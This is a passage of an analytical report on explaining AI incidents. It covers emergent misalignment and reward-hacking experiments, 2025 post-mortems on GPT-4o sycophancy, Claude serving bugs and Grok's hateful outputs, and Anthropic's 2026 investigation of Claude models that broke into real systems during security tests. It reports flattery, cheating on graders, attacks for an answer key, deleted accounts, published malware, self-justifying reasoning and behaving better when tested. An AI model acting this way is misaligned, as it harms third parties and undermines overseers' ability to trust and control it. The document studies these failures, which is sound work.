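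It is also uncertain how much of this applies to products. GPT-4o was a commercial model, but most of the bad examples were artificial. When the researchers used incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. They found one natural case by accident. An internal version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained without the usual safety data, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not mentioned it. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made this more common. The researchers think the original fault was probably another case of training that generalised badly, but they did not establish its cause.

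### A rival explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that nobody needs an evil persona to explain the effect. On their account, a model that learns to give bad answers will also give them to other questions that it represents in a similar way. They tested this on six open-weight models and four sets of bad examples, in 12 combinations. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the activity **x** that each of 822 test questions produced in the model, and calculated its distance from **μ**, the average activity for the training questions:

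distance = 1 − cos(**x**, **μ**).

The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data received more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A correlation of −1 would mean that the order of the questions by distance was exactly the reverse of their order by harm. The researchers can calculate the distance before they train the model, so they can use it to predict which questions will receive more harmful answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its score afterwards.

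Li and colleagues could probably predict the answer to a single question less well than the correlation suggests, because they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from the network layer that performed best. A judge's scores also agreed only moderately with people's. Adding a few random word fragments to the end of a question barely changed its meaning, but the average harm score varied widely, and distance did not reliably predict this variation. A direction that the researchers fitted to the misaligned models' earlier answers did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75 for added fragments and paraphrases.

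Another experiment tested whether misaligned models share one internal direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A developer who had found the direction in one incident and removed it from another model could have made that model give more misaligned answers.

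This is a serious problem for any account that attributes misbehaviour to a single mechanism. It is less of a problem for OpenAI's fuller account, in which different training data activate different combinations of features and insecure code produces the most unusual combination. Li and colleagues' argument against personas is also weaker than their title suggests. When they instructed untrained models to act evil, distance and harm were almost uncorrelated on average, but the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. Fine-tuning could also strengthen a persona that appears mostly in response to familiar kinds of question. Both explanations would then be partly right, one about which character the model imitates and the other about when it does so.

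### Rewards for cheating

Developers rarely train a model on insecure code deliberately, but reward hacking is a common risk in reinforcement learning. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether reward hacking could cause wider misbehaviour (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They used programming tasks from the company's real training and told the model about ways to cheat, either by first training it on invented documents that described them or by describing them in the prompt. The models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming, for instance by cooperating with malicious users or sabotaging work.

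According to Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three measures reduced the problem. Developers could prevent the cheating, add varied safety training based on human feedback, or use *inoculation prompting*, where the instructions during training ask the model to cheat, so that cheating counts as following instructions. In an example Anthropic gives, a model trained on demonstrations of cheating with such instructions did not learn to cheat. Similarly, the same insecure code had a different effect when users had requested it, because of the request. A pattern found in one kind of training suggests a remedy that works in another, which is good evidence that researchers have found something general.

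*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites evidence that people can still draw out the bad behaviour from inoculated models. In settings that did not involve emergent misalignment, inoculation also made two of six models more likely to comply with explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

Researchers outside Anthropic could not repeat the experiment exactly, because its models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, built an open version at the UK AI Security Institute. They used four open-weight models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS, and about 70,000 invented documents. When the documents were the models' only source of information about the cheats, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

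Cheating was much more consistent than wider misbehaviour. In the worst run with documents alone, a small Olmo model had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% across six tests. About 10.8 percentage points of that came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. In a second run with a different random seed, the rate on that test was 39%.

The study also included comparison models that went through the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model clearly behaved worse than its comparison model. The difference was less certain for the smaller one, because its comparison model had also drifted towards misbehaviour. The documents also made two of the four models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic had not found in its own model. Some of the misalignment blamed on rewarded cheating may therefore come from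 the documents.

Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and trained two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied programming tasks where the models could discover ways to cheat. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. Both also cheated more on new tasks, mostly ones similar to the training tasks. But training did not increase misalignment on the six tests from Anthropic's study. This was still true when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was evil, which they thought might make the training affect more of its behaviour.

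The same two models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about cheating may teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait of a bad character, and that without these documents the model may learn only a collection of tricks. They can't rule out that their training was too short or badly tuned. Either way, the claim that rewarded cheating leads to general misbehaviour is too simple.

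In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model of the same class as the company's large Opus models on 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. They meant this to approximate what would have happened if Anthropic had made no serious effort to prevent cheating. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked systems it had no permission to touch to obtain an answer key. The model they started from never did this.

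Yet the trained model appeared well behaved in tests without an obvious grader or a reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. A developer who relied on ordinary alignment tests could therefore easily miss the problem. The model's behaviour seems to be a case of what OpenAI calls *reward-seeking*, in which a model represents whatever is grading it and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. It is closer to the pattern that Yudelson and Ivanov found than to a generally evil character, although this model would do far more harm for a score.

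*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning models on cheats that did little harm made them more likely to use cheats that required serious harm and evading oversight. Without this training, several commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, cheated on fewer than 10% of such tasks, though they may have behaved better because they detected that they were being tested.

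All these accounts explain reward hacking in terms of training. Anthropic's studies come closest to production because they used the company's real training environments, but the researchers deliberately gave the models knowledge of cheats or chose environments with known flaws. The studies therefore show what a company's training could produce if it went wrong. Whether a released model has the same fault depends on how much cheating its developers missed.

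### From an experiment to an incident

An experiment can show that a fault in training is able to cause a behaviour, but the same behaviour may have other causes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that developers train 1,000 models and accidentally reward cheating in 100 of them. Half of those 100 later attack a system without permission, as do a tenth of the other 900. That makes 50 + 90 = 140 models that misbehave. The chance that a misbehaving model had been rewarded for cheating is

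50 / 140 ≈ 36%,

even though cheating made the behaviour five times as likely. About 10 of the 50 would presumably have misbehaved anyway, so cheating made the difference in only about 40 of the 140 cases. Nobody knows the real numbers, and without them a laboratory result can only add a suspect. Qi and colleagues, who also ran their model through simulations of recent incidents, accordingly call reward hacking a "plausible risk factor". The same reasoning applies to research that links human ratings to sycophancy.

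To connect a mechanism to one incident, investigators need evidence about the model involved. They could search its training records for rewarded cheating, check whether the behaviour became more common during training, and ideally train the model again without the suspected cause. Usually only the developer can do this, and retraining a large model is expensive. Investigators can more easily replay the incident with small changes to the situation, but this identifies what prompted the behaviour rather than where the tendency came from.

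Even a developer with full access to its training data may not find what caused a behaviour. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of one contributing fault, the models' habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. It found no definitive root cause. The habit appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued, which suggests that the training environments did not directly reward it. Adding more alignment training made the habit rarer, but this does not show that a lack of such training caused it.

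Experiments show more clearly what a developer could have known. Since February 2025, a company that fine-tunes a model on flawed code or bad advice has had a published warning that the model may also give harmful answers on other subjects, along with questions it can use to check. If the company skips the check and this happens, its process has failed, even though the effect is not fully explained and does not appear in every model.

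Reward hacking is a harder case. Developers have known for years that models cheat, and the 2025 experiments suggested that cheating might spread to other behaviour. Companies can reasonably be expected to look for flawed training tasks and to test what a model will do for a high score. But Qi and colleagues say that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking, and replications have found conflicting results on when it spreads and how far. So a company could act on every published warning and still release a model whose behaviour nobody could have predicted from its rewards.

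## Developers' reports on faults in released chatbots

When a chatbot misbehaves, its developer can examine training records, test results and internal messages that outsiders rarely see. Companies sometimes publish their findings as a *post-mortem*, a written account of an incident, its causes and the planned remedies. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI explained faults in chatbots they had released. OpenAI traced the fault in its chatbot to training, Anthropic to the software that runs its models, and xAI to the instructions it had given its model.

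### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Some answers were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that ChatGPT praised a user for speaking the truth after the user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

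OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about. Developers test many small changes to training separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model and evaluate it for release. During reinforcement learning, they score each answer with several weighted reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update included changes to the use of feedback, to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and to the age of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, including one that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

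In OpenAI's checks, the combined model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Employees who specialise in the model's manner talked with it at length, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its published rules prohibited it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users.

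OpenAI decided to launch the update because users in the A/B tests had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. It expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance, and its release notes had too little information about what was new. After two days of monitoring, it changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

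Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, and their account makes the warning look stronger. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and praising the user. Three employees said this team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

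OpenAI's report, by contrast, states that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed it outside the formal test results. The difference affects how much blame the managers deserve. If the team named the problem, the managers overruled a specific warning. General unease is a weaker warning, because a few testers probably feel uneasy about many releases that turn out well, and hindsight makes their unease look wiser than it did at the time.

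### What researchers already knew about sycophancy

Researchers had published evidence of this tendency more than two years earlier. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback increased sycophancy in Anthropic's internal models, which had up to 52 billion weights. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports this result and found a similar problem in Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% when the number of weights increased from 8 billion to 62 billion, and by another 10% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Training the models to follow instructions also made them more likely to repeat a user's opinions.

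In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2.

To find out whether human ratings encouraged this behaviour, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. They compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6%. People also tended to prefer truthful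 answers.

Companies usually turn such choices into a reward by training another network, called a *preference model*, to predict which answer people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested the one Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The comparisons were unusually tough because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

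A developer reading this research in early 2025 would have learned that rewarding users' approval could make a model more sycophantic, but not that it always would. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds they measured became less common.

Developers could also have tested for sycophancy. Georgetown Law lists two public collections of tests for it, one from Anthropic and one from Sharma and colleagues' study. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed its own test in 2022, while OpenAI was still working on one when it released HH.

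### How several harmless changes can tip the balance

Nobody had publicly predicted that this combination of changes would make GPT-4o so sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) later worked out mathematically when training on human preferences makes models more sycophantic. They observe that earlier studies had not established how biased ratings lead to a biased reward, and how that reward then leads to a more sycophantic model.

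The idea is easiest to see when a user has made a mistake and the model has only two possible answers, one that agrees and one that corrects the user. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp[β(*r*₁ − *r*₀)],

where *r*₁ is the reward for agreeing and *r*₀ the reward for correcting. β measures how hard the training pushes the model towards high rewards. Agreement becomes more common whenever its reward is higher, and stronger training makes the shift larger.

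Suppose, purely for illustration, that a main reward signal scores the correction one point higher, while thumbs ratings score agreement two points higher. If the thumbs ratings have a share *w* of the total weight, the difference in reward is

*r*₁ − *r*₀ = −(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 3*w* − 1.

Training discourages agreement if *w* is less than one third and encourages it if *w* is more. If β is 2 and a model initially agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, training reduces this to about 10% when *w* is 0.2 but raises it to about 40% when *w* is 0.5. A developer might therefore find that thumbs ratings do no harm at a low weight, then weaken the main signal for an unrelated reason and end up with a model that flatters users. OpenAI has not published how it weighted its training signals, and the real signals are more complicated than in this example, so outsiders can't check whether something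 similar happened to GPT-4o.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a reward model pick the best of several answers. As the theory predicted, giving it more answers to choose from increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased it on the others.

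People's ratings do not always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared answers in three collections of human preferences. In each collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

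When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Chatbot Arena is probably closer to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, but the comparison suggests a developer would have to examine its own data to know what the ratings reward.

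Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The study makes a broad effect more plausible, although its invented profiles differ from ChatGPT's memory.

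OpenAI could have found the problem without any of this later theory by measuring sycophancy in the finished model. Steven Adler, who once led testing for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have had such tests, but asks what they would have shown (*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*). By August, OpenAI could report a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, GPT-5, where lower is better. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes these figures, along with early results from real conversations, in which sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

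OpenAI could therefore have measured the sycophancy, but a test in April might not have stopped the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. If OpenAI had tested only whether the new version, HH, was much worse than GG, it would have been comparing HH with a poor standard.

### Three bugs in Claude's infrastructure

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become less reliable. Some found Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and others got code with syntax errors. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problems to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models.

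From 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers made the error more common, and two days later it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

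The foreign characters came from a configuration error on 25 August in servers that used TPUs, chips designed by Google. The error occasionally gave a high probability to word fragments that should almost never appear.

The remaining bug was in the step that chooses each fragment of text. Once the model has given each possible next fragment a probability, ordinary software discards the least likely and picks one of the rest at random. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding the most likely fragments. A hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method omit the most likely one. If the model had given "Paris" a 95% chance of completing a sentence about the capital of France, the software could discard "Paris" and choose from the rest.

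Anthropic's engineers had noticed a related symptom in December 2024 and written a workaround. In late August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, and removing it exposed the deeper fault. The bug was hard to diagnose because it depended on details that seemed irrelevant, such as which calculations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

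Anthropic took weeks to diagnose the problems. Its tests did not detect the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

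Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, records how the diagnosis developed. By 9 September the company had found and fixed two bugs, and it thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate them. Three days later it said that one of these bugs had also affected an older model, Opus 3, and that it had identified the causes of all the reported problems. It replaced the approximate method with an exact one and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

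Opacity probably delayed the discovery of these faults, but it did not cause them. A chatbot can give a poor answer even when its software and hardware work correctly, and nobody can work out from the model's weights what the answer should have been. Engineers could still find the bugs without understanding the network, by running the same model on different systems, comparing the results, and examining the software and hardware responsible for any differences.

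### Grok's changed instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up supposed violence against white South Africans in response to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time. According to the company's statement, which IT-Online quotes, the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated xAI's policies.

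xAI did not name the person, who had got around its code-review process, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add further checks on changes to them and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. The company had blamed another unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

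It is hard to judge how much this explains without knowing whether the new instruction applied to every question or only to those about South Africa. If it applied to every question, Grok did as it was told, but otherwise something else must explain why the topic appeared elsewhere. Grok said its prompt applied even to unrelated questions, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that language models often invent such details. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible.

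A worse incident began late on 7 July, when xAI updated some of the code around Grok. For 16 hours, the chatbot posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, and at one point it called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had unexpectedly restored some old instructions. xAI's staff ran *ablations*, experiments in which they removed parts of the instructions to see what changed, and identified three passages as the main causes. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

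According to xAI, the passages made Grok prioritize engaging users over its other values and copy any hatred already in a thread. This is plausible for replies to extremist posts. Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed in a similar way in 2016, when Twitter users got it to praise Hitler within 24 hours of its release (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). But Engadget reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting, which copying cannot easily explain.

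The ablations identified what set off the behaviour but not why Grok responded so strongly. An instruction not to fear giving offence could have made it merely rude. Perhaps the three passages together evoked a type of character that Grok had learned from its training text, much as narrow training on bad examples seems to do in emergent misalignment. xAI did not report testing this idea, or say whether another company's model would have behaved the same way with the same instructions. That comparison would have helped to separate the effect of the prompt from that of Grok's training.

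Musk suggested that the instructions were only part of the problem. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's extremes through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). He expected a later model to be much better.

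The next model, Grok 4, soon had a related fault with a simpler explanation. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" joke. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) documented.

### Results on the four tests

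The two Grok incidents need separate entries because an unauthorized instruction explains the May incident better than the old instructions explain the July one.

| | GPT-4o, April | Claude, August–September | Grok, May | Grok, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was this kind of failure known beforehand? | Yes, from research since 2022 | Yes, as ordinary software faults | Yes, as misuse of staff access | Yes, from Tay |
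| Would an available measure have prevented it without new theory? | Probably, a sycophancy test or more weight on testers' doubts | Probably, closer testing of live systems | Yes, a review that staff could not bypass | Probably, a trial on hostile threads |
| Can investigators say why this model did it and a similar one did not? | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Does the explanation predict new cases? | Only roughly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

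The Claude bugs satisfy the last two tests because the explanation also identifies which customers should have been unaffected. The faults involving TPUs did not affect people who used Claude through other companies' platforms. Misrouting was much rarer on those platforms. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

The compiler fault is the least clear-cut of the three, because the engineers reasonably believed they had already fixed its cause. In that respect it resembles one of Downer's epistemic accidents. But the engineers lacked knowledge about a compiler, whose code people can read and correct, not about a neural network.

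If badly degraded answers count as an AI incident, these bugs refute the claim that every AI incident happens entirely because no one understands neural networks. For readers who consider such answers too mild to count, the May Grok incident is another counterexample if xAI's account is right, because someone gave the chatbot a bad instruction and it followed it.

GPT-4o is better evidence about the partial claim. OpenAI had no theory for predicting how the combined changes would behave, and with one it might have avoided the incident. But it already knew that sycophancy was a risk, had decided that its models should not be sycophantic, and released this one without measuring its sycophancy. On the evidence available before the launch, the incident was mainly a failure of process and, to a lesser extent, a failure to understand how the changes would combine.

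The July Grok incident is the least explained, since nobody outside xAI can say why three fairly ordinary-sounding instructions led Grok to praise Hitler. xAI could still have prevented much of the harm by testing the instructions on abusive threads before using them in public.

### What companies choose to report

All these classifications depend heavily on what the companies chose to disclose. OpenAI's initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to too much attention to short-term feedback. It did not mention the testers' doubts or the missing sycophancy test. Willison had called this explanation thin, and he welcomed the fuller report of 2 May, comparing it to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

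OpenAI's fuller post-mortem describes changing the system prompt as a remedy but does not list the original prompt among the causes, although it may have been one. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted that prompt, which reportedly told GPT-4o to "try to match the user's vibe".

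If the extracted text is genuine, the instruction closely resembled Grok's instruction to reflect the tone of other people's posts. If OpenAI had published a fuller account in May, xAI might have had a useful warning two months before Grok's worst failure.

Companies may also prefer announcing a new procedure to admitting that they don't understand what happened. Adding a test or a review step sounds like progress, and a company can promise it without knowing the exact cause. OpenAI promised sycophancy tests, earlier trials with volunteers and the power to block a launch over a model's behaviour, all of which would be sensible under several different explanations of the fault.

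Such promises are also hard to check. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The public could see some of the results in xAI's case. In May, the company promised stricter checks on prompt changes and constant monitoring, but less than two months later unwanted instructions reached Grok through another route and remained active for 16 hours.

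A company can fix a fault without finding its cause. When OpenAI restored the previous version, it removed every change in the April update at once, so the improvement could not show whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, memory, newer data or the system message had mattered most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams identified the cause as the excessive weight given to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its public report, calling its explanation an early assessment. Retraining the model with each change removed in turn could show which mattered most, much as xAI's ablations identified the instructions that mattered.

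Companies sometimes have reason to understate how well they understand an incident. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT. A company in that position may prefer to say that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and OpenAI did write in its post-mortem that it cannot predict every issue. Anthropic, by contrast, was responding to some users' suspicion that it deliberately lowered quality when demand was high. In a passage of its post-mortem that Willison quotes, Anthropic denied this and attributed the problems users had reported to "infrastructure bugs alone". This explanation is convincing because of its technical detail, but it was also the one that best answered the accusation.

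Evidence that the company did not select, such as employee interviews and court documents, can correct for some of this. Georgetown Law's open questions for OpenAI included what the company knew about sycophancy before the launch, who approved the update and how earlier versions had scored. Companies also choose which incidents to write about. They can explain a software bug more easily than a strange behavior that appeared during training, so published post-mortems probably overrepresent incidents with clear causes.

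## Investigations of Claude's unauthorised actions in security tests

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. One clear cause was an unintended internet connection in a partner's test environment. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew its view that the incidents were mostly operational failures and said that the models' reasoning and conduct had also been at fault.

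### The diagnosis of 30 July

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can break into computers. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the "flag", from a machine on a simulated network. Anthropic switches off the filters that normally stop customers from using Claude for hacking, to find out what the model can do.

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of those runs. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built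 the test environments, had left the machines online.

The search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found another incident, from January, while collecting material for an outside review. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, and found no other case as serious.

| Model | Other problem with the exercise | What the model did | How it described its target |
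|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Downloaded the real company's user records and, in one run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None reported | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised the company |
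| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outsider's system and read one person's information | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew about to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. Claude had been told to attack a target and given a false statement about the internet, with no limits on where to look for the flag, so Anthropic thought Claude's mistake was arguably reasonable. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three models, had stopped by itself after recognising a real company.

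On this reading, the incidents were process failures. Anthropic said checking the environment's connections beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran, or reading the logs more thoroughly could have prevented them or made them less likely.

Some evidence in the July report already fitted this reading poorly. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided the internet must be fake, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. Anthropic said Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what it wanted, but still accepted the model's written reasoning as a guide to what the model believed.

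By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. It fully reversed its original position on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It named the two faults as *biased reasoning*, where a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, where a model keeps trying to finish a task even when this could do harm.

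### How Anthropic investigated

Anthropic's investigators began by reading the reasoning that the models wrote between actions. This text shows the reasons a model gave at the time, but it does not always include everything that influenced the model.

The investigators also cut off a transcript at a chosen point and asked the model a question, such as whether its actions might affect real people. The answers depended on the wording. The model often gave a different account when asked "What's going on?" than when asked "Are you connected to the real internet?"

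Another method, *resampling*, is closer to a controlled experiment. Investigators edit one part of a transcript, let the model continue from there many times, and compare its actions with those that follow the unedited version. The edited passages and simulated responses can't reproduce the original environment perfectly. The model also starts from a record in which it may already have misbehaved, so it may simply continue misbehaving.

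Finally, the investigators used interpretability tools to look for differences between a model's internal activity and its words. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns internal activity into a written description, but the description can include details that are not in the activity. Another tool measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word, but it produces only single-word scores, which are hard to interpret.

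Anthropic trusted the written reasoning and the answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But these methods work only if a model can identify why it acted and reports this honestly, which the investigators doubted. Resampling does not require this, although its results can change with small details in the setup. Other language models graded most of the outputs, and people could check only some of the grades. Comparisons between two conditions are therefore more dependable than any single percentage.

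### Evidence of biased reasoning and recklessness

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident in isolation. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of cases. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in the other 27%.

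Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. The separate copies had not seen the earlier context, including the statement that Claude had no internet access, and anyone told this should need more evidence to conclude that a system is real. Bayes' theorem gives the standard way to combine such a statement with later evidence:

odds of real = initial odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ.

Each *r* is how many times more likely a real system is to produce an output than a simulated one, and the outputs are assumed to be independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt justifies initial odds of 1 to 1,000 in favour of a real system, and that a real system is twice as likely as a simulated one to produce each output. The odds are about even after 10 outputs, because 2^10 is about 1,000, and about 1,000 to 1 in favour after 20.

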